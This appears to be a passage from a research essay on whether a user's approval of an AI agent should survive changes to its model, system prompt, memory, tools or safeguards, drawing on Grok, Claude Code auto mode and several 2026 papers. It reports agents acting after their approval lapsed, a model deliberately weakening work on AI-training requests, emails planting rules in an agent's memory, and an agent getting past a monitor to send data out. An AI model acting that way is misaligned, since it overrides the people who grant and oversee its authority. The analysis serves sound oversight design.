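*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a similar experience with a Claude model of the 4.6 generation, under a fixed name, and concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior". One of the biases the researchers measured had halved on a later run, while a related one had not changed. In June the model had used extended reasoning on 59 percent of the repeated questions. When the researchers tried to recover the June behaviour, the configuration they arrived at used extended reasoning on all of them.

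*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and treats this as a sign of silent changes to the infrastructure. Models rarely write exactly the same code twice, so a single failure is weak evidence of such changes and could just as well be chance.

### A detectable change and a relevant one

A test that can detect one step of extra training will flag many changes that no user would care about. A five-point drop in the probability of "Yes" after the letter "x" does not show what the assistant does with mail. Such a test can also miss changes that users would care about. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could make answers shorter without altering the first token, and their method would not detect it.

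To find out whether a change matters to a grant, somebody has to test what the grant covers. For the mailbox assistant, the developer could give the old and new models the same 200 emails, some containing hidden instructions from an attacker, and count how often each model tries to do something the employee did not approve. If the old model does so twice and the new one twelve times, the difference is unlikely to be chance and is directly relevant to her consent. If both do so twice, the result gives no reason to end the grant, though the new model may still write in a different style.

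This test's two hundred emails will include few of the rare situations in which an agent does the most harm, and someone has to decide in advance how many additional mistakes are acceptable. Still, the test measures the right thing, and lightweight monitoring can help decide when to run it, especially after an unannounced change.

### GPT-4o: complaints instead of consent

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT without asking users first when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back for some users after they complained. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* concluded that users hate change and that changing a product with 700 million weekly users is hard. Restoring a model after protests helps users attached enough to complain, but does little for those who never notice the replacement.

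The reprieve lasted about six months. On 30 January 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Developers using the full model through the API were unaffected at the time and can keep it until January 2027, although OpenAI did announce that a chat-only API version would end that February, according to VentureBeat. People who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT thus had about two weeks to prepare, while companies that built products on it had three months from the later API notice.

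OpenAI's help page *What to expect when models change* acknowledges that losing a familiar model can be frustrating and points users to personality settings and crisis support, but it does not offer them a choice. The page also explains that earlier conversations can carry over to newer models, including what users have shared about their interests and goals. OpenAI presents this as continuity, and most people probably welcome it. But it also means that a new model receives what users confided to an old one without OpenAI asking them again.

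ChatGPT can also change models within a conversation. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that passes messages on sensitive or emotional subjects to another model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that it names the active model when asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). In August 2026, users on OpenAI's forum reported answers from a smaller model although the label still read "5.6 Sol used". Staff replied in the thread that access to some models may be limited because of account activity, but would not give details of the checks (*5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, 2026). The users' technical evidence is thin, but the reply confirms that subscribers can lose access to a model they selected, and a wrong label would prevent them from noticing.

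### Microsoft: administrators choose, and defaults matter

Microsoft has added Anthropic's models to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which originally ran on OpenAI's. Administrators had to opt in at first, but Microsoft later turned the models on by default for many customers. Administrators at those customers could still opt out, but if they did nothing, they accepted the new supplier.

Azure's Model Router applies the same principle to developers, choosing a model for each request from a pool that Microsoft maintains. In the summer of 2026, Microsoft added versions of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to the pool (Microsoft, 2026). According to InfoQ (2026), applications on the default settings could then reach models that their developers had never evaluated and lost access to four older ones, "with no deployment and no version bump".

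Developers can restrict the router to models they have chosen, which keeps new models out until someone adds them. InfoQ objects that most teams will not have changed this setting. The restriction protects only customers who knew about it before the change.

### Should a new model need fresh consent?

The argument for asking for consent again is that the permission now goes to a different decision-maker. Months of good experience with one model are only partial evidence of how the next will behave. Two models can react in opposite ways to the same situation, as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra did when a tool gained a suspicious new field.

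One objection is that there would be too many consent requests, but the number depends largely on how the developer specifies the model. An assistant that follows an alias such as "chat-latest" would have to ask about every seven weeks. One that uses snapshots could wait much longer, because Anthropic commits to keeping Claude Fable 5.2 for at least a year after its release and Azure normally keeps a model for 18 months. One request a year or so is not an unreasonable burden for one assistant, though an employee with ten assistants would get about ten requests a year.

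The objection that delay can be harmful is harder to answer. Laboratories often replace models with safer ones, and a user who ignores a request for consent would stay with a model that is more vulnerable to attacks. Once the old model is retired, users who refuse the new one lose the assistant, and many will consent just to keep it.

Users are also poorly placed to judge a model change. An employee who sees a dialog announcing that GPT-5.1 will replace GPT-4o can't tell from the names how the models differ. The developer can run the 200 emails through both models, and the administrator at the employee's company can ask to see the results. Their approval is therefore more informative than hers, provided that somebody actually runs the test and someone other than the developer checks the results.

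The objections are strongest when the new model comes from the same company, passes tests related to the grant and can act only with the user's confirmation. The employee checks the mailbox assistant's drafts, so she sees most of a new model's mistakes before anyone else does, and a notice is enough. If the assistant could send mail unattended, she would learn of a mistake from the recipient, and the case for asking her before the switch would be much stronger.

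When a change of supplier would send a user's mail to a company that did not receive it before, the developer should ask for her consent again, even if the new model tests well. She can judge that change without understanding either model. Apple's rule on third-party AI already requires apps to name the recipient, and a developer who switches suppliers can name the new one in the consent dialog.

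## Changes to instructions, memory and safety settings

A developer can change what an agent does without changing the model or tools the user approved, by editing the text the model receives with each request. Of the six changes to the mailbox assistant, the reworded system prompt and the new memory work this way. The relaxed filter for prompt injections makes it easier for a stranger's instructions to get through, though it leaves the developer's instructions unchanged.

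### Why one line can change an agent

Each time an agent calls its model, the harness assembles one long text from the system prompt, the tool definitions, any saved memories and the conversation so far. The model then predicts the next token from all of this text. A new line in the system prompt can therefore change its output in every conversation with the product, even though its weights stay the same.

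A line in a system prompt can affect behaviour it doesn't mention. In April 2026, Anthropic added a length limit to Claude Code's system prompt, allowing 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. When users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these showed a 3 percent drop for two models, and the company withdrew the limit four days after introducing it.

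Asking users to consent to the word limits would not have helped, since even the developer had failed to predict their effect. Better testing might have helped. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every edit to Claude Code's system prompt, and it gradually releases any edit that might make the product less capable.

Prompt edits can also repair faults quickly because they require no retraining. In April 2025, OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt to discourage flattery as a temporary fix while it rolled back a faulty model (Willison, 2025). A rule requiring each user's consent before any edit would have delayed that fix.

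### Grok: three prompt changes in 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to users publicly on the social network X. In February 2025, an xAI employee added an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The employee had not asked anyone for confirmation, according to the company's co-founder Igor Babuschkin, whom Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes. xAI lets people read Grok's system prompt, so users spotted the line and the company removed it. Babuschkin took this as a sign that the system was working.

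In May, users noticed that Grok was bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, such as how often HBO had renamed its streaming service (Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement, in which the company said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The person who made it, whom xAI did not name, had circumvented the company's review of prompt changes. xAI promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and to publish its system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment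 on every change.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed an update to code that supplied the bot with instructions. The update went live at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, stayed live for 16 hours and unexpectedly brought back old instructions that should no longer have been in use. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to reply "just like a human". xAI then deleted the old code and published a new system prompt, according to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

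xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, wrote in a letter to members of Congress, which Jewish Insider obtained, that the incident involved "no alterations to model parameters, training data, or fine-tuning". Other services that used the same model were unaffected. If this is accurate, a few sentences changed the bot's behaviour so much that its makers had to switch it off, even though the model's weights stayed the same.

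Lim also wrote that xAI carries out extensive evaluations before any update, but neither the letter nor the public statement, as the press quoted them, names anyone who approved this one. Lawmakers had asked in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025) which safety tests xAI completes before it updates Grok, and whether it had followed a different process in May.

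Publishing the prompts did not help much in July. Over the holiday weekend before the incident, xAI had also edited Grok's public instructions, telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims (PolitiFact). It removed the directive on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI itself blamed the sentence about offending people, which had never appeared among the published prompts, as Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. xAI was updating the published copy by hand, and anyone who followed the changes on GitHub might well have blamed the "politically incorrect" directive instead.

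A fingerprint of the system prompt could fail in the same way if it covered only the file where a developer stores the prompt. To catch a change like the one in July, it would have to cover all the standing instructions the model receives after the developer's code has assembled them. Outsiders usually can't see that text, so they would have to rely on the developer to compute the fingerprint.

A fingerprint would also flag every corrected comma, so for the mailbox assistant it is more useful to ask whether an edit changes when the agent acts or only how it writes. The software company's new wording tells the model to draft replies to any message that looks urgent, which lets the assistant start work that the employee used to start herself. As with a new model, a notice is enough while she checks and sends every draft, but the company should get her consent first if the assistant can send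 mail without her checking it.

### How memories and skills become standing instructions

A saved memory reaches the model in much the same way as a system prompt. The agent reads a statement in a conversation, an email or a tool's output, and the harness stores it. The harness then adds the stored text to the model's input in later sessions, so a sentence that would have influenced one answer can influence hundreds.

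Skills are reusable procedures, sometimes including code, that an agent loads for relevant tasks. An agent can get a skill from somebody else or write one from its own experience. Either way, the agent can still be following the skill long after the user has forgotten it exists.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent that a user has authorised to find out why a test fails. The agent saves untrusted tool output as a general rule, replaces a local test with a skill that uses the network, and then hands the next phase to a subagent that releases software. If the original approval still applies, the changed agent may be able to use passwords, network access and release rights that the user meant for a much simpler agent.

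Saved text can cause trouble even when it doesn't come from an attacker. Zhang and Zhang cite research in which harmless experience made agents less safe in high-risk settings. They also cite work in which attackers used experiences that were correct in one setting to teach an agent a harmful general rule.

### Should a new memory affect an old approval?

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a digital certificate that names an agent's model and includes a fingerprint of its tools. If the tools change, the agent loses access until a person or organisation authorises it again. Zhou deliberately leaves memories and preferences out of the fingerprint, so they can change without affecting access. The certificate also has no field for the system prompt.

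Zhou's reason is that the tools that determine which actions an agent can take rarely change, while the memories and conversations that determine which of them it chooses change all the time. A certificate that covered both would keep expiring. Zhou still thinks memory can cause harm, including through attacks in which planted text spreads through an agent's work. For these attacks, the proposal relies on a tamper-evident record of each step's inputs and outputs, which lets investigators trace the planted text afterwards.

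Zhang and Zhang put an update to persistent memory in the same class as a change of model or system prompt, because each can alter how the agent selects its actions. They cite Zhou's scheme and object that an approval may no longer fit even if the tools are identical. They think an update should prompt a new consent dialog only if the changed part can influence an action that the approval is supposed to control. They also think the approval should specify the kinds of change after which it remains valid.

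Suppose the mailbox assistant remembers that the employee likes short replies signed with her first name. Under Zhou's scheme, this memory requires no fresh consent, which is the right result. Zhang and Zhang's scheme would give the same result if the approval allowed memories about style. If the approval allowed no changes to memory, the assistant would stop working every time she corrected its tone.

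Suppose an email says "Invoices from this supplier should always go to the address below", and the assistant saves this as a rule, but the address belongs to a fraudster. The assistant's tools haven't changed, so it keeps its access under Zhou's scheme. If those tools include "forward", it may send invoices to the fraudster for weeks, and the record will help someone identify the email responsible afterwards. Zhang and Zhang recommend tracking where such a memory came from, restricting what the agent may save, and requiring a review before the memory has serious consequences. Their approach is clearly better here, because a forwarded invoice can't be recalled.

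It is also harder to build than a fingerprint comparison, which requires no judgement, because a preference and an order can look alike in a list of memories. "She doesn't like being asked to confirm things" sounds like a preference, but an agent that acts on it may skip a safety step. Zhang and Zhang present a formal model but have not measured how often it would interrupt people over harmless changes.

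The source of a memory is easier to check than its meaning. If the employee tells the assistant to forward a supplier's invoices to her accountant from now on, she has already given her approval, and another dialog would add nothing. If the same rule comes from an email, the assistant should ask her before saving it. As a second safeguard, the harness can ask for confirmation before any mail goes to a new address, whatever prompted the assistant to send it. This works even if the harness has misclassified the memory, but only while the confirmation step stays in place.

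### When the safety checks themselves change

Many people give an agent broad access because they expect it to ask before doing anything serious. An employee may let an agent use a "send" tool on the understanding that she will confirm each message. If a later update removes the confirmation step, her recorded permission stays the same, but it now lets the agent send messages without her approval.

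Zhang and Zhang therefore treat changes to approval rules, logging and other safeguards more strictly than changes to memory. They want such changes to "fail closed", meaning that the agent's access stops unless somebody with authority from outside the agent makes the change. The agent must not be able to make it with its ordinary permissions. Anthropic follows part of this advice in Claude Code's automatic review. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the review's default rules block attempts by the agent to disable logging or modify its own permission settings.

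Under Zhang and Zhang's model, a system may always reduce an agent's authority without asking, and requiring consent for a stricter filter would make little sense. But people may still need to know about a restriction, as a dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed in June 2026. Anthropic made the model less effective, without notifying the user, when a request concerned building highly capable AI, such as designing the infrastructure to train it. Its methods included modifying the prompt, according to a passage quoted in *Behold Mythos!* from the system card, the technical document released with the model.

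Anthropic's stated reason, reproduced in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, was concern about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that critics accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible, but kept the restriction (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). Developers who had switched an existing agent to Fable 5 could have received deliberately weakened work and assumed the problem was hard. The system card disclosed the practice, just as Urban VPN's privacy policy disclosed its collection of AI chats, but few users of either product are likely to have read the relevant document.

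### Claude Code switches to automatic review

Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic introduced an opt-in alternative called auto mode, which it described as a research preview (Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*). In auto mode, a language model classifier reviews the actions that Anthropic considers potentially harmful. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

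On 7 August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would become the default a week later. The effect depended on the customer's plan and on what they had already chosen:

| Customers | What happened in August | Kind of consent |
|---|---|---|
| Pro, Max, Ultra and Team users who had not set a default | New sessions started in auto mode, with a notice in the product | Notice, with the option to switch back |
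| Users on those plans who had set a different default | They might get a one-time prompt asking whether to switch | A fresh request |
| Users with a pinned default, including one set by a Team administrator | Nothing changed | The earlier choice remained in force |
| Enterprise customers and those using the API or a cloud platform | Auto mode stayed off unless they turned it on | A decision to opt in |

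Anthropic planned to make auto mode the default for the last group the following month, and promised to notify Enterprise administrators first. Once the default changes, an administrator who does nothing accepts it for every employee, much as Microsoft's customers did when Microsoft turned on Anthropic's models in Copilot.

The company asked for fresh consent only from people who had already expressed a preference, and treated everyone else as having none. That is reasonable for users who never thought about the setting, but some will have left it alone because it already did what they wanted. A developer who connected Claude Code to important files, knowing it would ask before each command, had no reason to choose manual approval explicitly. That developer received only a notice, not a request for consent, even though the change removed the safeguard they relied on.

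Anthropic's main defence is that automatic review is safer than the way most people use the prompts, and it cites an experiment in which the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. Auto mode also tightened control for users who had been letting almost everything through. Many had written rules that let Claude run any Python command without asking, for example, and auto mode suspends such rules while it is on. But it loosened control for people who read each request. Anthropic's engineers acknowledged this when they introduced the feature, writing that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for somebody who carefully approves every action by hand.

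The engineers also found that the classifier had trouble judging whether a user had consented. In a test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, an early version let 17 percent through. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, has not agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history. The sample was small, and Anthropic has since improved the classifier, but the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

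On 22 October, Anthropic updated the announcement to say that, from the following week, most of its Claude apps would also start new sessions in auto mode for Pro, Max and Team customers. Enterprise administrators would again get an email before the switch reached their organisations. The update does not mention a one-time prompt for people who had chosen a different setting, so it gives individual users notice at most.

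The evidence for this extension is also weaker. Anthropic tested auto mode in Claude Code before making it the default there, and says in the update that the published data apply specifically to that product, although it used the findings to strengthen auto mode elsewhere. Programmers can usually undo a bad edit because their tools keep earlier versions of each file, but an email can't be unsent once the recipient has read it. The update does not list the apps it covers or explain whether the automatic check replaces the confirmation that Claude's Gmail connector requests before sending a message. If it does, people who allowed Claude to send mail because they would see each message first should be asked again before that confirmation is removed.

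## Rules for deciding whether an approval survives a change

Nobody can judge every prompt edit, saved memory and tool update by hand, so software that manages grants needs a rule it can apply automatically. Researchers proposed several such rules in 2026. The rules differ in what they compare before and after a change, and in whether a difference ends the whole grant or only removes some of its permissions.

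### Exact matching

The simplest rule is to end the approval as soon as anything on a fixed list changes. Zhou's certificates apply this rule to an agent's model and tools. Whenever the agent tries to use a credential, such as one for a mailbox, a verifier computes a new fingerprint of the agent's tools. If the new fingerprint differs from the one in the certificate, the verifier refuses access, whatever the agent was about to do.

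The fingerprint of an open-source tool covers its code, so it changes if someone replaces the code but keeps the tool's name and version. For closed-source tools, the fingerprint covers only the public description.

Zhou tested the scheme on a chain of five agents that made real calls to Claude. The scheme detected all seven staged attacks and raised no false alarms in 90 runs without an attack. The lack of false alarms is little evidence of how the scheme would handle ordinary updates, because a fingerprint can't distinguish a harmless update from a hostile one.

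According to Zhou, an agent with ten tools that each change weekly would need about 520 certificate operations a year. Each takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, and Zhou calls the burden negligible, which is true for the computer. But Zhou also requires a person or organisation to authorise every change, and ten decisions a week about a single agent would be a heavy burden for an employee. Zhou suggests two ways to lighten it. A certificate can accept a range of tool versions, and short-lived certificates can renew automatically. Both let some changes through without anyone's decision, so the matching is no longer exact. Some loosening is probably unavoidable, because about half of the registry's multi-version servers had changed their listings.

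The certificate also can't show whether a laboratory has put a new model behind an old name. Zhou proposes checking for this by replaying recorded inputs and comparing the answers. If a substitute model would fail the comparison on a share *p* of all prompts, it passes *n* independent checks with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Fifty passes in a row therefore rule out, with 99 percent confidence, any *p* above about 9 percent. A model that misbehaves only on the rare email containing an attacker's instructions could easily have a *p* below that. Replay also requires a model that gives consistent answers to the same input. In Zhou's tests at the least random setting, repeated answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 matched in 99 percent of their characters, but those from Kimi K2.5 matched in only 17 percent.

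### Three triggers, and an agent that consents for its user

In Kadaboina's protocol for agents that call other agents, each of the three triggers has a different consequence. When the called agent publishes new terms, the calling agent identifies the changed clauses and consents again. When the calling agent's own capabilities change, it reevaluates every clause, even though the terms are the same. When the human behind the calling agent changes, the agent creates a new consent record in the new person's name.

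A change in capabilities matters because an old consent record contains one agent's reading of the terms. In Kadaboina's example, an agent running GPT-4o accepts a ban on "aggregation" of data, and a fine-tuned model that understands the word differently then replaces GPT-4o. To detect such changes, the calling agent computes a fingerprint of its model name, tools, system prompt, temperature, and settings for reasoning and retrieval. Unlike Zhou's fingerprint, this one would change when the mailbox assistant's developer rewords the system prompt.

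The protocol does not require the calling agent to ask its user before consenting again. After a model change, the new model decides whether to accept the called agent's terms, but nobody asks the user whether the new model should act for them. The called agent benefits most because it holds the authoritative record of who accepted which terms. Kadaboina acknowledges, when discussing American contract law, that the user can be bound by the new model's decision without knowing about it.

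In Kadaboina's formal model, no call goes through after a capability change until new consent is given. But the calling agent reports its own fingerprint, and the called agent has to trust that report because it can't verify it. A dishonest agent could therefore keep sending its old fingerprint after a change.

Kadaboina's protocol has an advantage over an all-or-nothing certificate because a calling agent can dispute a single clause, and the called agent then blocks only the functions that clause governs. The trigger is still crude, because any difference in the fingerprint sets it off. Kadaboina leaves open how to separate important changes from trivial ones, and whether an agent may finish a task that was under way when the change happened.

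### A ceiling and an envelope

Zhang and Zhang replace the single comparison with two limits, both fixed when the user makes the grant. The *effect ceiling*, written B, is the set of everything that may ever happen under the grant. Each effect in it combines a type of action with a resource, such as saving a draft in a particular mailbox. The *transition envelope* lists the kinds of change the grant may survive. A monitor outside the agent enforces both:

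1. The monitor classifies every change to the agent or its situation. If a change is of a kind that the envelope does not include, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action.
2. If the grant survives, the system proposes the authority that the agent needs for its current task. The monitor computes the active authority, P, as P = proposed authority ∩ B, where ∩ means the overlap of two sets.
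3. The monitor allows an action only if everything the action requests lies within P. It also checks any limits in the grant on the number of actions, on delegation and on the purpose.

Suppose the approved set B lets the assistant read one mailbox and save drafts in it. After an update, the assistant also proposes to send mail. It can keep reading and drafting because B covers both, but the monitor blocks sending, and the user sees no dialog. Only a new grant can add sending to B.

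Below the ceiling, the system can reduce the agent's authority at any time. To increase that authority, or exchange one power for another, the system needs evidence of a kind specified in the grant, such as a good record on earlier tasks. No record can raise the ceiling. The common advice to give agents more freedom as they prove themselves is risky because an agent, or an attacker who controls it, can often produce the evidence, for example by passing tests that the agent itself runs. If good performance can eventually remove every limit, the user is protected only by the highest level of authority the agent can reach through its own conduct. A firm limit below the ceiling therefore has to depend on something the agent can't produce, such as a person's signature or an independent evaluation.

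An agent's authority also tends to grow over time, because evidence accumulates and nothing forces the system to give powers back. Zhang and Zhang suggest removing any power the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps. Removing a power requires no consent, though the agent can regain it the same way it first earned it.

### Six kinds of change

To write an envelope, somebody has to sort changes into kinds. Zhang and Zhang propose six:

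| Kind | Examples | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | New model or provider; edited instructions, skills or memory | Evaluate the agent again; continue only if the grant allows this kind of change |
| Capability | New tool, network access or credential; new code behind a tool | Recalculate the active authority; reduce it or request a limited new grant |
| Delegation | New subagent; changed model or prompt in a subagent | Give the subagent less authority, tied to its part of the task |
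| Task phase | From drafting to sending; from testing code to releasing it | Limit authority to the current phase and check before the next |
| Trust context | Text from an email, web page or tool becomes a lasting instruction | Track its origin, restrict what the agent may save, review before serious effects |
| Enforcement | Changed approval rules, sandbox, logging or undo function | Stop until somebody with authority outside the agent makes the change |

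The six kinds of change overlap. For example, when the assistant saves a sentence from an email as a rule, the change belongs under both trust context and control state. No kind automatically requires a new approval, because whether one is needed depends on what the grant allows.

Task phase is the most useful addition because no fingerprint can detect when it changes. A coding agent that moves from testing to publishing still has the same model, instructions and tools, but publishing is much harder to undo than testing.

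Changes that such a list treats as harmless can be harmful in combination. An envelope might allow both new software components and edits to configuration files, and one of each could together open a connection to the internet. Zhang and Zhang call this the main open problem in their model. They recommend that the monitor also estimate, before each action, everything the changed agent could do.

### Why an approval can lapse when no new effect is possible

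The ceiling and the envelope are independent, which gives four combinations:

| | Proposed authority stays within the ceiling | Proposed authority exceeds the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| The envelope includes the change | The grant continues | The grant continues, and the monitor blocks the excess |
| The envelope does not include the change | The monitor suspends the grant | The monitor suspends the grant |

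The case at the bottom left calls for caution because a ceiling limits the types of thing an agent can do, but not how well the agent chooses among them. Suppose the mailbox assistant's developer switches to another company's model. The assistant can still only read mail and save drafts, so B excludes everything it did before. But the new model may be more or less likely than the old one to put one client's prices into a reply to another. If the employee wants her approval to depend on the supplier, she needs a different type of limit.

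### What the ceiling guarantees

Zhang and Zhang prove a *non-amplification theorem* about the ceiling. Under certain assumptions, every protected effect that an agent produces lies within at least one ceiling that the user issued, no matter how often the agent changes. For one action under one grant, the proof is a single line, in which ⊆ means "is contained in":

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ P ⊆ B

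The first step is an assumption, the second is the monitor's check, and the third follows from the definition of P as an overlap with B. The short version of the theorem has four assumptions:

- *Complete mediation.* Every protected effect has to pass the monitor.
- *Sound requests.* The request that the monitor checks must include everything the action will actually do.
- *Containment.* All active authority, including that of subagents, must lie within a ceiling the user issued.
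- *Monitor integrity.* The agent can't alter the monitor.

A longer version derives containment instead of assuming it. A subagent may receive only authority that its parent has and its own task needs, and the chain of delegation must end. It also requires that the monitor apply its checks correctly and that the monitor's description of the agent cover everything the agent can currently do. Each action must also fall within a single grant. Otherwise, permission to read a payroll mailbox and separate permission to send email from one's own mailbox could together justify forwarding a payslip, although neither grant covers it.

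Zhang and Zhang show with an example that the monitor's information has to be complete. A user lets a coding agent edit files and run tests, but not use the network. The harness then loads a network tool without notifying the monitor. The monitor checks the agent's request to run tests against outdated information and allows it. The agent runs the tests and sends the output to an outside server. It can repeat this without limit, even though the monitor follows its rules every time.

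The mailbox assistant would have trouble meeting even the first assumption. Its tools run on another company's server, which holds a token for the mailbox. If the mailbox is in Gmail, a token that allows drafting also allows sending, so the server could send mail without going through a monitor in the assistant's own software. The guarantee would need a monitor between the tool server and Gmail, or enforcement by Google.

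The theorem also does not cover information leaks. An agent could read a secret under one grant and include it in an ordinary-looking message written under another, and both effects would still be within their ceilings.

### A change that is relevant, and a change that alters authority

Shajari separates two questions that a fingerprint merges. A change is *authorization-relevant* if it could affect the evidence, conditions or permissions behind an agent's authority. It is *authority-material* only if a new evaluation gives the agent different authority from before. Three events in the life of a trading agent show the difference:

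- The account balance falls. The agent can afford less, but no permission depends on the balance, so the change is not even relevant.
- The agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and the compliance department withdraws its clearance for one order of $8,000. That order must stop, but the agent's general limit is the same. The change is relevant and not material.
- An untested model replaces a tested one. The old test results are still accurate, but they describe a different model. If permission to trade live depended on them and no other evidence supports it, the agent loses that permission, and the change is material.

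This distinction can spare people many requests for consent. If a new model does as well as the old one on the developer's 200 test emails, the mailbox assistant's authority stays the same, and the employee needs at most a notice.

Shajari's scheme recalculates what an agent may do but, unlike an envelope, does not separately test whether the old grant survives. If a new supplier's model performs just as well, authority stays the same unless the policy names the supplier as a condition. The envelope is safer here because it suspends the grant after any unlisted kind of change, while Shajari's scheme responds only to declared dependencies. Shajari's prototype covers only trading with a simulated broker, and discovering undeclared dependencies remains an open problem.

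### Whether agents notice that an approval has lapsed

Time can pass between an approval and the action it permits. In Shajari's example, the system approves an order under version 41 of the agent's authority and puts it in a queue. Before the order is sent, the trading limit falls and the version becomes 42. A check just before the order is sent has to reject it, or the old approval still takes effect.

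*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about three agent products, for flaws that have since been fixed. In five of them, an approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it. For example, the programming tool Cursor still treated an MCP server entry as approved after somebody had edited the command in it. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval had never covered. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern a single product, OpenClaw, so the collection doesn't show how common the fault is.

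An agent might in principle notice a lapsed approval and stop by itself. To test this, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change, such as an update to a ticket. The instructions permitted the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the approval was withdrawn or one of the conditions changed. The agent got no signal, or a plain notice, or access to a tool for checking the status. The table shows how often each model finished the task without valid authority:

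| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The totals for Fable are smaller because Anthropic's filters blocked some of the tasks. The first column makes the models look a little worse than they should, because in 22 of the 36 runs nothing they could read would have revealed the change. In the 14 runs where rereading would have helped, GPT still went ahead 8 times and Sonnet 9 times. A status tool helped only the models that used it. GPT checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none.

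A notice works well for the three strongest models and is easy to send. It can't replace a check by the service that carries out the action, because an approval can lapse after the agent last checks it. In a second experiment, agents fixed software bugs and published the result. When the service checked only that the code repository was unchanged, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published all 12 times after their approval had silently lapsed. When the service also checked the approval, it blocked every such attempt, and in 11 of 12 runs the agent published to a separately approved test site instead, as its instructions allowed.

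These experiments changed the approval or the facts around it during a short task. They did not replace the agent's own model or instructions, a change the agent is probably even worse at noticing, since a new model has no experience of being the old one.

Checks at the last moment can also be too strict. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, a reviewer approved two edits to a ticket at version 7. The first edit moved the ticket to a new version, so the service refused the second. This happened with all five models. Exact matching of a whole agent is impractical because it is too strict in the same way.

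### The six mailbox changes under three rules

We can compare the rules using the mailbox assistant. Exact matching here uses a fingerprint of the whole agent, including its instructions, settings and memory, while tool-only matching uses a fingerprint of the tool definitions.

For the third rule, suppose the ceiling allows reading the mailbox and saving drafts. The envelope includes new wording in the system prompt, new model versions from the same laboratory that pass the developer's tests, new tools, memories the employee dictates herself, and stricter safeguards. This envelope is fairly generous because she still checks and sends every draft.

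| Change | Exact matching | Tool-only matching | Ceiling and envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system prompt tells the assistant to draft unasked | Asks | Misses it | Continues |
| A new model version appears behind the same name | Misses it if the fingerprint contains only the name | Misses it | Continues if the tests go well; misses it if nobody reports it |
| The tool server adds "send" | Asks, and drafting stops meanwhile | Asks, and drafting stops meanwhile | Drafting continues and sending stays blocked |
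| The tool server moves to another company's machines | Asks if the fingerprint includes the address | Misses it | Asks |
| The assistant starts to remember facts from emails | Asks, and asks again after every new memory | Misses it | Asks once |
| The developer relaxes the prompt-injection filter | Asks | Misses it | Asks |

In this example, exact matching triggers too many consent requests, including one for a prompt edit that needs only a notice and one for every saved memory. Tool-only matching triggers a single request and misses the other five changes, three of which should trigger one. Zhou's certificate does no better, because the model's name stays the same.

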